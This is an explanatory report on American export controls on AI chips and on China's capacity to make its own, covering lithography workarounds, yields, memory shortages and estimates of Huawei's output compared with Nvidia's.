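# Can China's home-made AI become a military problem for the United States and Taiwan?

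## Which chips can China get, and what is the dispute about?

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep China from getting the best artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines needed to make them. China has responded by making its own AI chips, with manufacturing technology that the world's leading factories reached around 2018. The dispute is over whether AI that runs on those chips could become a military problem for the United States and Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims as its territory.

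AI depends on chips because its core work is multiplying grids of numbers, as *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip first built to draw video-game images, does thousands of those multiplications at once. Military AI needs these chips too. When the US Defense Department began Project Maven, its first large effort to bring AI into military work, its existing computers could not cope, and the project had to buy GPUs in bulk and build new infrastructure around them, according to Gregory Allen's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Allen also quotes the line "No chip, no AI" from a 2018 report by Tsinghua University in Beijing.

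### What an AI chip is

An AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 combines a logic chip, which does the calculating, with stacks of memory chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A very wide channel carries data quickly from the memory to the logic chip, which sits idle whenever it has to wait for data. Del Sozzo and colleagues tracked Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from the mid-2000s to 2025 and found that computing speed, at the 16-bit precision common in AI, doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and speed of the memory took more than three years to double. Memory has therefore become a tighter constraint over time, and a country that can make the logic chip but not the memory cannot make a competitive AI chip.

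Chipmakers label each manufacturing generation of logic chips in nanometres, such as 7, 5 and 3, though the number no longer measures any part of the chip. Each new generation fits more transistors (tiny switches) into the same area, so a chip can do more calculation per second and per watt. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's leading contract chipmaker, makes Nvidia's recent chips with custom processes at least one full generation past the 7-nanometre class. China's own AI chips are still in the 7-nanometre class.

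The main obstacle to making more advanced chips is lithography, the step in which a machine uses light to print a circuit pattern onto a silicon disc. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light, which can draw much finer lines in one pass. Chinese factories have DUV machines, but the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of EUV machines, is not allowed to sell them to China. In this report, "native production" means making AI chips whose logic and memory both come from factories in China, even if some of the machines in those factories are foreign.

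Developers use AI chips for training, which builds a model from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model, for instance to answer a question or pick out a ship in a satellite image. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes many thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, while a single inference request may occupy a handful of chips for seconds. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to train large models doubles every 6 to 10 months. The speed of a single chip takes about 17 months to double, so developers need more chips as well as faster ones.

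To add up chips of different makes, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (first shipped in 2022) that would have the same computing power on paper. American regulators use a similar measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each operation. The H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is a little under 16,000. Nvidia's later H200 has the same TPP because Nvidia improved only the memory, which is about 40 percent faster and makes the H200 noticeably better at inference. Both measures are crude because they leave out memory, the links between chips, software and breakdowns, all of which matter when comparing Nvidia's chips with Huawei's Ascend line, the most widely used Chinese AI chips.

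### The American controls, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, began the current series of chip restrictions on 7 October 2022. Its announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), covered finished AI chips, anything bound for a Chinese supercomputer, and equipment for factories in China that make advanced chips. Logic chips counted as advanced at the 16- and 14-nanometre generations and below. Licences for Chinese-owned factories making these chips were subject to a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials would normally refuse them. BIS also barred Americans from helping such factories without permission.

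The restrictions applied to all of China, not just to military buyers. According to Allen, this was because the older ban on military customers had failed: American companies obeyed it, but resellers inside China passed the chips on to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. In March 2023, the Netherlands and Japan also announced controls on chipmaking equipment. By Allen's count, those two countries and the United States make nearly 90 percent of world sales of such equipment.

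In October 2023 the bureau closed a gap in its 2022 rule, which had restricted a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia had responded to that rule by selling China versions with slower links. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) describes how the new rule removed link speed from the test and added a limit on performance density, which relates a chip's performance to its area, so that buyers could not simply assemble the same power from a larger number of small chips. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China now also needed a licence anywhere in the world.

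On 2 December 2024 the bureau extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), including foreign-made HBM that falls under American jurisdiction, which matters because South Korean companies dominate the market. It also added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and 3 types of software to the controlled list, and 140 organisations to a trade blacklist called the Entity List, according to BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). Its stated aims were to slow China's development of advanced AI with military potential and to impair the growth of a Chinese chip industry that could do without foreign suppliers. The second aim shows that Washington was by then trying to stop China from making advanced chips as well as from buying them.

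President Donald Trump then loosened the policy. On 8 December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, though not its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, as Boak (2025) reported in *Trump says he'll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to 'approved customers'*. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the formal change on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and below a set memory speed, which include the H200 but not Blackwell. Sellers had to certify, among other things, that shipments to China would not exceed half of what they had shipped to American customers, that the end use was not military, and that an independent American laboratory had tested the chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, argued in its press release that controlled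 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the change could cut the performance gap between the chips that controlled countries may buy and the best available elsewhere from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

Relatively few H200s seem to have reached China. Washington approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to a congressional committee cited in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. Beijing, which wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, then restricted imports. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, citing Reuters, reports that by November 2026 some 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong and several of the largest Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. On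 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips to China in its latest quarter and was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and did not rule out resuming shipments.

The latest step concerns chips that never enter China. "Remote access" means renting computing power in someone else's data centre, and its legal position was unsettled before November 2026. The bureau's older guidance had treated the service as outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chinese developers therefore rented high-end Nvidia chips in South-East Asia and elsewhere. On 15 November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to end such arrangements, and it took effect four days later. Suppliers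 now need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 H100s or H200s, a small cluster by the standards of frontier training.

The rule also covers chips already in place, so a foreign data centre needs permission to start serving Chinese customers above the threshold, even with hardware it installed years ago. Operators that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and the bureau will judge requests case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting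 GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's guide, also lists a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion to China.

Congress may add more restrictions. By early December 2026 its leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence legislation, though none was yet law. According to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, the Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking exported chips, and the Match Act would tighten limits on equipment from companies such as ASML.

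### What that leaves China

As of December 2026, Chinese developers use Nvidia chips they bought legally and stockpiled, a limited number of H200s, smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, and Chinese-made chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access to chips abroad provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. If those estimates are right, more than two-fifths of the supply comes through channels that Washington is now trying to close. Any estimate of smuggling is uncertain, but it seems clear that China will depend more on its own factories as the foreign channels narrow.

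Beijing is pushing the same way, which is one reason analysts disagree about whether the controls help or hurt the United States. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, told Pak, in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, that the new rule would slow Chinese AI companies and also hand Chinese chipmakers "the whole Chinese market". Both effects can happen, but AI companies feel the shortage now, while a larger home market takes years to lead to better chips.

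### Three meanings of "militarily problematic"

People who argue over China's chips often have different dangers in mind, and evidence about one may say little about another.

The narrowest danger is that AI gives the PLA better weapons, faster targeting and quicker decisions on the battlefield. In 2023 BIS named military planning, logistics, radar, signals intelligence and jamming as uses of concern. Allen adds the simulation of hypersonic missiles and nuclear weapons, which runs well on the same GPUs. Whether this danger is real depends on how many chips each job takes and whether the PLA can get and use that many, and hardly at all on the size of the American supply.

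A broader worry is that China could build AI strong enough to shift the overall balance of power between it and the United States. BIS raised this in 2024 when it described AI with "the potential to change the future of warfare", and pointed to models that might process intelligence very quickly or make cyberweapons easier to develop. The danger depends on how far China's best models and total computing power trail America's. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, wants democracies to keep as large a lead as possible, partly so that they can slow down for safety. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, objects that nobody in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough, and that many accounts of China catching up mistake ambitions for achievements. Qian's objection affects how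 much weight to give the worry, but it does not show that America's lead is safe.

The remaining possibility is that China gains an advantage only if Taiwan's chip factories stop. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, along with most of the world's other advanced chips, so a war or blockade could cut off much of the American supply of new ones. Factories on the Chinese mainland might keep running. Even if China were far behind in peacetime, it could then make more new AI chips than the United States during a long war, although the chips already in American data centres would keep working. This possibility is related to the "silicon shield", the idea that Taiwan's chip industry deters an attack on the island.

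### Two broad answers

Those who see a serious problem argue that China can already make usable AI chips, that it will make more of them each year, and that many military tasks need far less computing power than training a frontier model. They also argue that losing Taiwan's factories would hurt the United States more than it would hurt China.

Sceptics argue that poor yields (the share of chips that work) and scarce memory will keep Chinese output far below American supply, which is also growing faster. They think the PLA's data, people and command system are harder problems than its chips, and that the United States could keep using the computing power it has already installed during a shutdown in Taiwan.

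## How does China make AI chips without the best machines, and what limits the number?

China makes AI chips on older lithography machines by printing each of the finest circuit layers in several steps instead of one. This works, but it is slow and ruins many chips. At the end of 2026, however, memory supply limits production more, because Chinese factories have barely begun to make the kind of memory that AI chips need.

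### Printing fine lines with older light

A lithography machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern, onto a coated silicon disc called a wafer. The light's wavelength limits how close together the lines can be. The best machines in Chinese factories are immersion DUV machines, which keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. In theory, the tightest spacing they can print in one exposure is half the wavelength divided by the lens's numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light it takes in. With a wavelength of 193 nanometres and a numerical aperture of 1.35, that is about 71 nanometres from the middle of one line to the middle of the next. In practice the limit is about 76 nanometres.

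Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker, now sells chips whose tightest wiring is spaced at 32.5 nanometres. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) measured the spacing by cutting open a Huawei phone processor for the research firm SemiAnalysis, and reported it in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*

One way past the limit is to expose the same layer more than once. The factory prints every second line, etches it, then lines up another mask to print the lines in between. Another way forms the lines with a single exposure. The factory prints coarse lines, coats them in a thin film, and strips away everything except the film on their sides, so that each coarse line leaves two thin ones. Repeating the coating and stripping gives four lines for each original. Engineers call this self-aligned quadruple patterning. Further exposures then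 cut the lines to length. The technique can bring the spacing down to 19 nanometres, according to *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach* by chentfred. But it restricts the layout of the chip, and the same article describes SMIC patent applications that would use it in some zones and repeated exposure in others.

Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC uses quadruple patterning for the lowest wiring layer and for the fins, the thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors. The two wiring layers above, at 38 and 40 nanometres, need only one round of film. TSMC has EUV machines to help make N6, a process of similar density, and N6 has no wiring much tighter than 40 nanometres.

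Every extra coating, etching and exposure takes up machine time that could have gone to another wafer, so the factory finishes fewer wafers a month. Each step can also drop a particle on the wafer or misalign a pattern by a few nanometres, which at these spacings may break a wire or join two that should be separate. JPMorgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into finished Ascend chips, against about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Slow production also delays learning, because an engineer who changes a step in January may not see finished chips until September.

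### What N+2, N+3 and N+4 mean

SMIC gives its processes labels such as N+2 and N+3, which news reports translate into nanometres inconsistently. The Kirin 9000S, a Huawei phone processor from 2023, used N+2, which engineers generally regard as a 7-nanometre process. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* mentions a belief that N+2 closely copies TSMC's N7. N+3 appeared in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030. *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, from TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, found the process "significantly less scaled" than the leading commercial 5-nanometre processes, though some observers had expected a 5-nanometre chip.

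Transistor density is a better guide than the labels. Ahmad and Wagner calculate it from the areas of two standard circuits. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI computing, provides the density figure for N3P, the TSMC process used to make Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

| Process | Example chip | Million transistors per mm² | Comparable process |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | Kirin 9000S, 2023 | about 93 (calculated here from cell dimensions) | TSMC N7 |
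| SMIC N+3 | Kirin 9030, 2025 | 113 | TSMC N6 |
| SMIC N+4 | None yet; probably Ascend 970, late 2028 | about 138 (projection) | TSMC N5 |
| TSMC N3P | Nvidia Rubin, 2026 | 224 | – |

A Chinese "5-nanometre" chip in a 2026 news report is probably an N+3 chip, with half the transistor density of Nvidia's newest chips. N+4 would fit the label better, but SMIC would probably need quadruple patterning on more layers to make it. Ahmad and Wagner expect moving from N+3 to N+4 to take longer and cost more than moving from N+2 to N+3.

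Density also overstates how good N+3 is. Apple's low-power phone core does 20 percent more integer work than the Kirin 9030's fastest core, and it draws 1 watt while the Kirin core draws 4.5. Part of that gap comes from Apple's better designs and part from TSMC's better transistors.

### Why Huawei moved to smaller dies

A factory cuts each finished wafer into rectangles called dies. Defects land more or less at random, so a large die is likelier to catch one than a small die. The simplest formula for the share of dies that work is:

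yield = e^(−area × defect density)

Here e is about 2.718, the area is in square centimetres, and the defect density is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre.

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, contains two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Its 2026 successor, the Ascend 950, contains two of about 400 square millimetres each, according to Epoch AI. SMIC does not publish its defect density, but at an illustrative 0.24 defects per square centimetre, about 20 percent of the larger dies would be free of defects (e^(−6.65 × 0.24)), compared with about 38 percent of the smaller ones (e^(−4.00 × 0.24)).

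The value of 0.24 is based on a reported yield. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from early 2025, cites a source who put SMIC's yield on these 665-square-millimetre dies at about 20 percent. The Financial Times reported 40 percent at the time, and CSIS suggests the newspaper's sources may have counted dies that worked only at reduced speed. For comparison, Nvidia's yield was roughly 41.5 percent when it moved its GPUs to TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2020.

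Smaller dies also fit the round wafer better. A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 80 of the larger dies or about 143 of the smaller ones. Each chip needs two dies, which gives the following number of chips per wafer before packaging:

| Defects per cm² (illustrative) | Yield, 665 mm² die | Yield, 400 mm² die | 910C-size chips per wafer | 950-size chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 51% | 67% | 21 | 48 |
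| 0.24 | 20% | 38% | 8 | 27 |
| 0.50 | 4% | 14% | 1 | 10 |

Huawei gains more from small dies when the process is worse, getting 2.3 times as many chips per wafer in the top row and nearly 7 times as many in the bottom row. The bottom row is plausible. CSIS reported yields of 50 to 70 percent for SMIC's phone processors, and for a die of about 137 square millimetres, the size of a recent Kirin, those yields imply roughly 0.26 to 0.5 defects per square centimetre.

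Huawei could use large dies in 2025 because many of them came from Taiwan. Officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend logic dies for shell companies acting for Huawei. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, so Epoch AI thinks yield drove the redesign. Each 950 has only 800 square millimetres of logic, against 1,330 in the 910C, though SMIC's denser N+3 process makes up some of the difference.

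TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) judged that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre AI chips, because they are much larger than phone processors and would have low yields. Smaller dies weaken this argument, and Huawei nonetheless aimed to make about 750,000 of one version of the 950 on N+3 in 2026. The objection still applies to cost, and Huawei cannot simply go back to big dies, because the formula predicts lower yields for them. The formula somewhat overstates these losses, since designers add spare circuits that can stand in for broken ones.

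### The scarcest of three inputs

A finished AI chip needs logic dies, stacks of HBM, and packaging, the step that mounts the dies and the memory together on a densely wired base. The Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 with the fastest memory, uses two logic dies and four stacks. A factory can therefore make no more 950DTs than the smallest of three numbers: its good logic dies divided by two, its good memory stacks divided by four, and the packages its assembly lines can handle. Packaging also ruins some chips, and industry sources told CSIS in early 2025 that about 75 percent of 910Cs were usable afterward.

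Memory is the input most likely to run short. At the illustrative defect density of 0.24, one logic wafer yields enough dies for 27 chips. If these are 950DTs, they need 108 memory stacks. Each stack in the smaller-memory version holds eight memory dies, so the 27 chips need 864 working memory dies.

Logic wafers are less scarce for Huawei. Making 750,000 950-type chips a year, if a quarter were lost in packaging, would take about 3,000 wafers a month at the middle defect density and about 8,600 at the worst. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (February 2026) put China's advanced output at just under 20,000 wafers, apparently per month. Huawei's phone and server processors are made on the same production lines, but these figures leave some room.

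Huawei's smaller rivals may run out of wafers while Huawei runs out of memory. CSIS's sources said that Huawei has the most influence over how SMIC shares out its capacity. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, see SMIC's limited production as a more immediate constraint than the designers' skill. Epoch AI treats memory as the limit through 2028 but accepts that logic or packaging might run short earlier, in which case its forecasts of Huawei's output would be too high.

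Packaging limits China's chip production less than any other input today. Chinese companies such as JCET and Tongfu have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. But Huawei plans to double performance with each generation up to the Ascend 970 in 2028, and the N+4 process will increase transistor density by only about 20 percent. Most of the gain must therefore come from larger dies or more dies in each package, and each added part raises the risk of ruining an expensive package.

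### Memory, and how the Ascend 950PR avoids the shortage

HBM is harder to make than ordinary memory because it requires stacking thin dies, connecting them through tiny vertical wires, and keeping the stack cool. China has mostly relied on foreign HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024. Bloomberg had reported the planned controls that August.

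That stockpile was due to run out in 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips this year: about 510,000 with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, only 240,000 with Chinese-made HBM, and the other 750,000 with a different kind of memory. Epoch AI describes the smuggling part of its estimate as speculative.

Even 240,000 may be too high. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, from Tom's Hardware, found in November that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. In late October, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory maker, planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, the generation before the newest, within two months. Its yield was only 20 to 30 percent, against about 70 percent at South Korea's SK Hynix, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. In tests, CXMT's chips performed more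 like SK Hynix's older HBM3. Huawei designs its own memory but does not say who makes it.

Huawei's main way round the HBM shortage is the Ascend 950PR, which has the same logic dies as the 950DT but slower memory. Epoch AI thinks the memory is probably a relative of LPDDR, the cheaper memory used in phones, which CXMT already makes in bulk. A purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Huawei, however, calls it HBM of its own design, and Tom's Hardware also lists it as HBM. The 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes a second between memory and logic, half as much as the 910C and 40 percent as much as the 950DT.

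How much memory speed matters depends on the job. A language model answers a question in two stages. In "prefill" it reads the whole prompt at once and does a lot of calculation for each byte it fetches from memory. In "decode" it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it must read through its stored parameters again for each token. For example, if a model had to fetch 40 gigabytes per token, the 950PR could write at most 40 tokens a second for a single user and the 950DT at most 100, however fast their logic dies were. Huawei therefore sells the 950PR for prefill and keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

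Prices suggest the shortage is real. Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent and blamed tight component supply, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Reuters reports that HBM bought through unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price.

More wafers and better yields would both ease the limit. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis estimates in which CXMT raises its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. If CXMT also matched SK Hynix's yield, it would get nearly three times as many good stacks from each wafer. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, counting only Chinese-made memory for Huawei. The limit should therefore start to ease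 in 2027 and ease substantially in 2028.

Financial incentives could delay CXMT's HBM production. Ordinary memory is in short supply worldwide, and CXMT's gross margin on its main business was about 85 percent in the first half of 2026, so it gives up very profitable sales with each wafer it moves to HBM. CXMT's share prospectus lists no HBM project, although the company is building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, due by the end of 2026. Beijing could press CXMT to prioritize HBM for AI chips, and the memory factory under construction in Shanghai, which should reach volume production in 2027, would make that easier.

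### New factories for logic chips

Reuters, citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reports that Chinese chipmakers aim to raise output of advanced logic chips from under 20,000 wafers to 100,000 within one to two years, and to add another 500,000 by 2030. These targets should be read with caution, because CSIS's sources had expected SMIC alone to reach 50,000 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2025. Either SMIC fell far short of that or the two counts cover different things.

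SMIC is no longer the only possible source of China's AI chips. Hua Hong, the country's second-largest contract chipmaker, has been preparing a 7-nanometre line in Shanghai with Huawei's help. It planned to have capacity for a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, and the AI chip designer Biren was already using the line for a trial design, according to Reuters' *China readies 7nm chip production in efforts to boost tech self-sufficiency*. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong on government orders. If so, sanctions on SMIC alone will be less effective than they used to be, because more than one company now has the know-how. Huawei is also adding two factories of its own.

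None of this will end the shortage quickly. In November, SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, forecast a severe capacity shortage in 2027 that would last until mid or late 2028 (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*). Much of SMIC's extra demand is for older kinds of chip, such as power-management parts, so his forecast does not directly measure AI chip supply.

### Imported machines and their upkeep

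China still imports many of the important machines its new factories need. SMIC makes its 7-nanometre chips on ASML's immersion machines. According to CSIS's sources, by December 2024 it had enough of them to make 85,000 wafers a month, including its 14-nanometre production, and had bought them before the Dutch controls of 2023. The shortage then was in American machines that etch the wafer, deposit films on it and inspect the results. The lack of inspection machines also kept yields low, because engineers could not find all the defects they needed to fix.

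SMIC got around this by taking over equipment from two other Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, and from a Huawei factory. American suppliers could legally sell to them because the buyers said they would make only less advanced chips. The transfer finished in early 2025. It worked because those companies had bought more machines than they needed, and SMIC cannot count on another surplus.

Lithography will probably become a constraint again if China pursues its 2030 target, because enough machines to make 85,000 wafers a month are not enough to make 600,000, and each move to a denser process takes more lithography time per wafer.

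Foreign machines also need spare parts, software and skilled engineers to stay accurate. A servicing ban wider than the current American one could hurt production sooner than a ban on new sales, because a factory can run without new machines but not for long without parts. It is unclear how many parts SMIC has stored, or how well Chinese engineers could maintain ASML's machines without its help.

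In July 2026, China began producing its own immersion DUV machines for limited commercial use (Li, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, 2026). Huawei and the lithography company SMEE are among those behind the effort (DIGITIMES, *Shanghai rises as China's lithography hub*, 2026). These machines could in time reduce China's reliance on ASML for 7-nanometre-class chips. To do that, they must run for months in a busy factory and align dozens of layers to within a few nanometres, which is much harder than printing a test pattern.

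### A Chinese EUV machine

EUV would remove the need for most of the repeated patterning. According to Jacobs, in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, a laboratory in Shenzhen finished a prototype in early 2025. It generates EUV light but had made no working chips when Reuters revealed it. The team includes former ASML engineers and used parts from older foreign machines, some bought at auction. The prototype's weakest point is its optics. ASML's machines depend on extremely precise mirrors from the German company Zeiss, and the Chinese institute working on a substitute is still several steps behind.

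The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. In October 2026 the Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no date, according to the Russian-language report *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) is cautious about such announcements.

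If China's prototype EUV machine produced a working chip, mass production would still be far off. ASML shipped its first research EUV machines in 2006, and TSMC did not sell chips made with EUV in large numbers until 2019. China may well need less time, because it knows that the approach works and has people who helped to build ASML's machines. Even so, Epoch AI's view that Chinese EUV will not matter before 2030 seems reasonable, and volume production in the early 2030s would be a success for China.

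### Stacking logic: LogicFolding

Huawei's other plan is to stack circuits using a technique it calls LogicFolding. The technique splits a circuit between two dies, places them face to face, and joins their copper contacts directly, a process called hybrid bonding. The two layers of transistors take up the area of one, and some signals travel a short distance between the layers instead of a long way across the chip.

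Huawei's Mate 90 Pro Max, a phone launched in October 2026, already uses this design, with two partly folded layers in its processor. Huawei reports 54 percent more transistors per square millimetre of footprint than the year before. It also reports 41 percent less power and 13 percent higher peak speed, but Epoch AI points out that Huawei measured the two gains at different settings, so a user cannot get both in full at once.

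Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in an AI chip until 2030, when the Ascend 990 is due, because folding a large, hot chip is much harder than folding a phone chip. Epoch AI gives an example using the same yield formula. If a 137-square-millimetre phone die yields 70 percent, both dies in a stacked pair work about half the time. At the same defect density, an 800-square-millimetre die yields 12 percent, and both dies in a stacked pair work only about 1 percent of the time. Huawei could avoid this multiplied loss by testing the dies first and bonding only good ones, but that does not help with heat. A phone chip draws about 10 watts and an AI chip hundreds, and the heat from one layer has to escape through or around the other.

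Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, based on counting the transistors in every stacked layer but the area of only one. Ahmad and Wagner count AMD's MI450X, a 2026 AI chip with stacked dies, the same way and get 460 million transistors per square millimetre, against 295 million for Huawei's 2031 target on a comparable measure. Stacking would improve Huawei's chips a good deal, but its competitors are also stacking, with denser layers.

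Stacking might not let China make more chips, because each folded chip needs roughly twice as much logic silicon and so would add to the demand for SMIC's wafers. A faster chip also needs faster memory to supply it with data. Huawei hopes eventually to bond memory directly onto logic, which would widen the connection between them.

Current export controls do little to stop China from making two-layer chips. Epoch AI finds that China can still buy most of the bonding and alignment machines this requires. The Dutch company Besi, a leading maker of hybrid bonders, made about 45 percent of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 percent in the first half of that year. The controls more tightly restrict some of the equipment for making vertical connections through the silicon, which Huawei would need for three or more layers and probably for its 2031 target.

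## How much computing power does China have beside the United States?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese companies can use far more than Huawei makes, because most of the computing power they own or rent comes from American chips. Fully domestic production is much smaller than Huawei's total, since many of its Ascend chips contain foreign parts.

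### Huawei's output in 2026, chip by chip

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips this year, roughly a quarter of Nvidia's output of about 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is far wider, with Huawei's chips equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million.

To convert chips into H100-equivalents, Epoch AI divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion a second. The Ascend 950 manages about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as roughly half an H100. The older 910C has no built-in support for 8-bit work, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, list 752 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the 910C and 989 trillion for the H100, which makes the 910C worth about three-quarters of an H100. Applying these ratios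 to Epoch AI's production figures nearly reproduces its total:

| Chip | Source of the memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, possibly Chinese | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 | 0.76 | 327,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
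| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1,500,000 | 0.58 | about 870,000 |

The average Nvidia chip of 2026 has about as much computing power as 3.9 H100s. If Huawei's 1.5 million chips were that strong, they would add up to nearly 6 million H100-equivalents instead of 0.9 million. Huawei's 2026 chips also have weaker specifications than the 910C they replace, because Huawei gave them smaller dies to improve yields. So although Huawei is making nearly twice as many chips as in 2025, its output of computing power is growing more slowly.

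The estimate is uncertain, but even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei reaches only 6 percent of Nvidia's total. Epoch AI also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends this year. That report adds less support than it seems to, because half of Epoch AI's own total also comes from a press report of Huawei's plans for the 950PR.

Huawei does a little better on memory speed, which matters more than calculation speed when a model is writing out an answer. The Huawei chips in the table have the combined memory speed of about 1.2 million H100s. Epoch AI's figures imply the equivalent of about 21 million for Nvidia, so Huawei's share is between 5 and 6 percent.

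### Why other estimates are lower or higher

The best-known alternative comes from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 paper by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. It sets out a median case based on the top of the published estimates and a high case with twice as many chips.

| AI chips made | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, McGuire's median case | 400,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
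| Huawei, McGuire's high case | 800,000 | 2,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Huawei, Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1,500,000 | – |
| Nvidia, McGuire | 4,500,000 | 6,750,000 | 10,125,000 |
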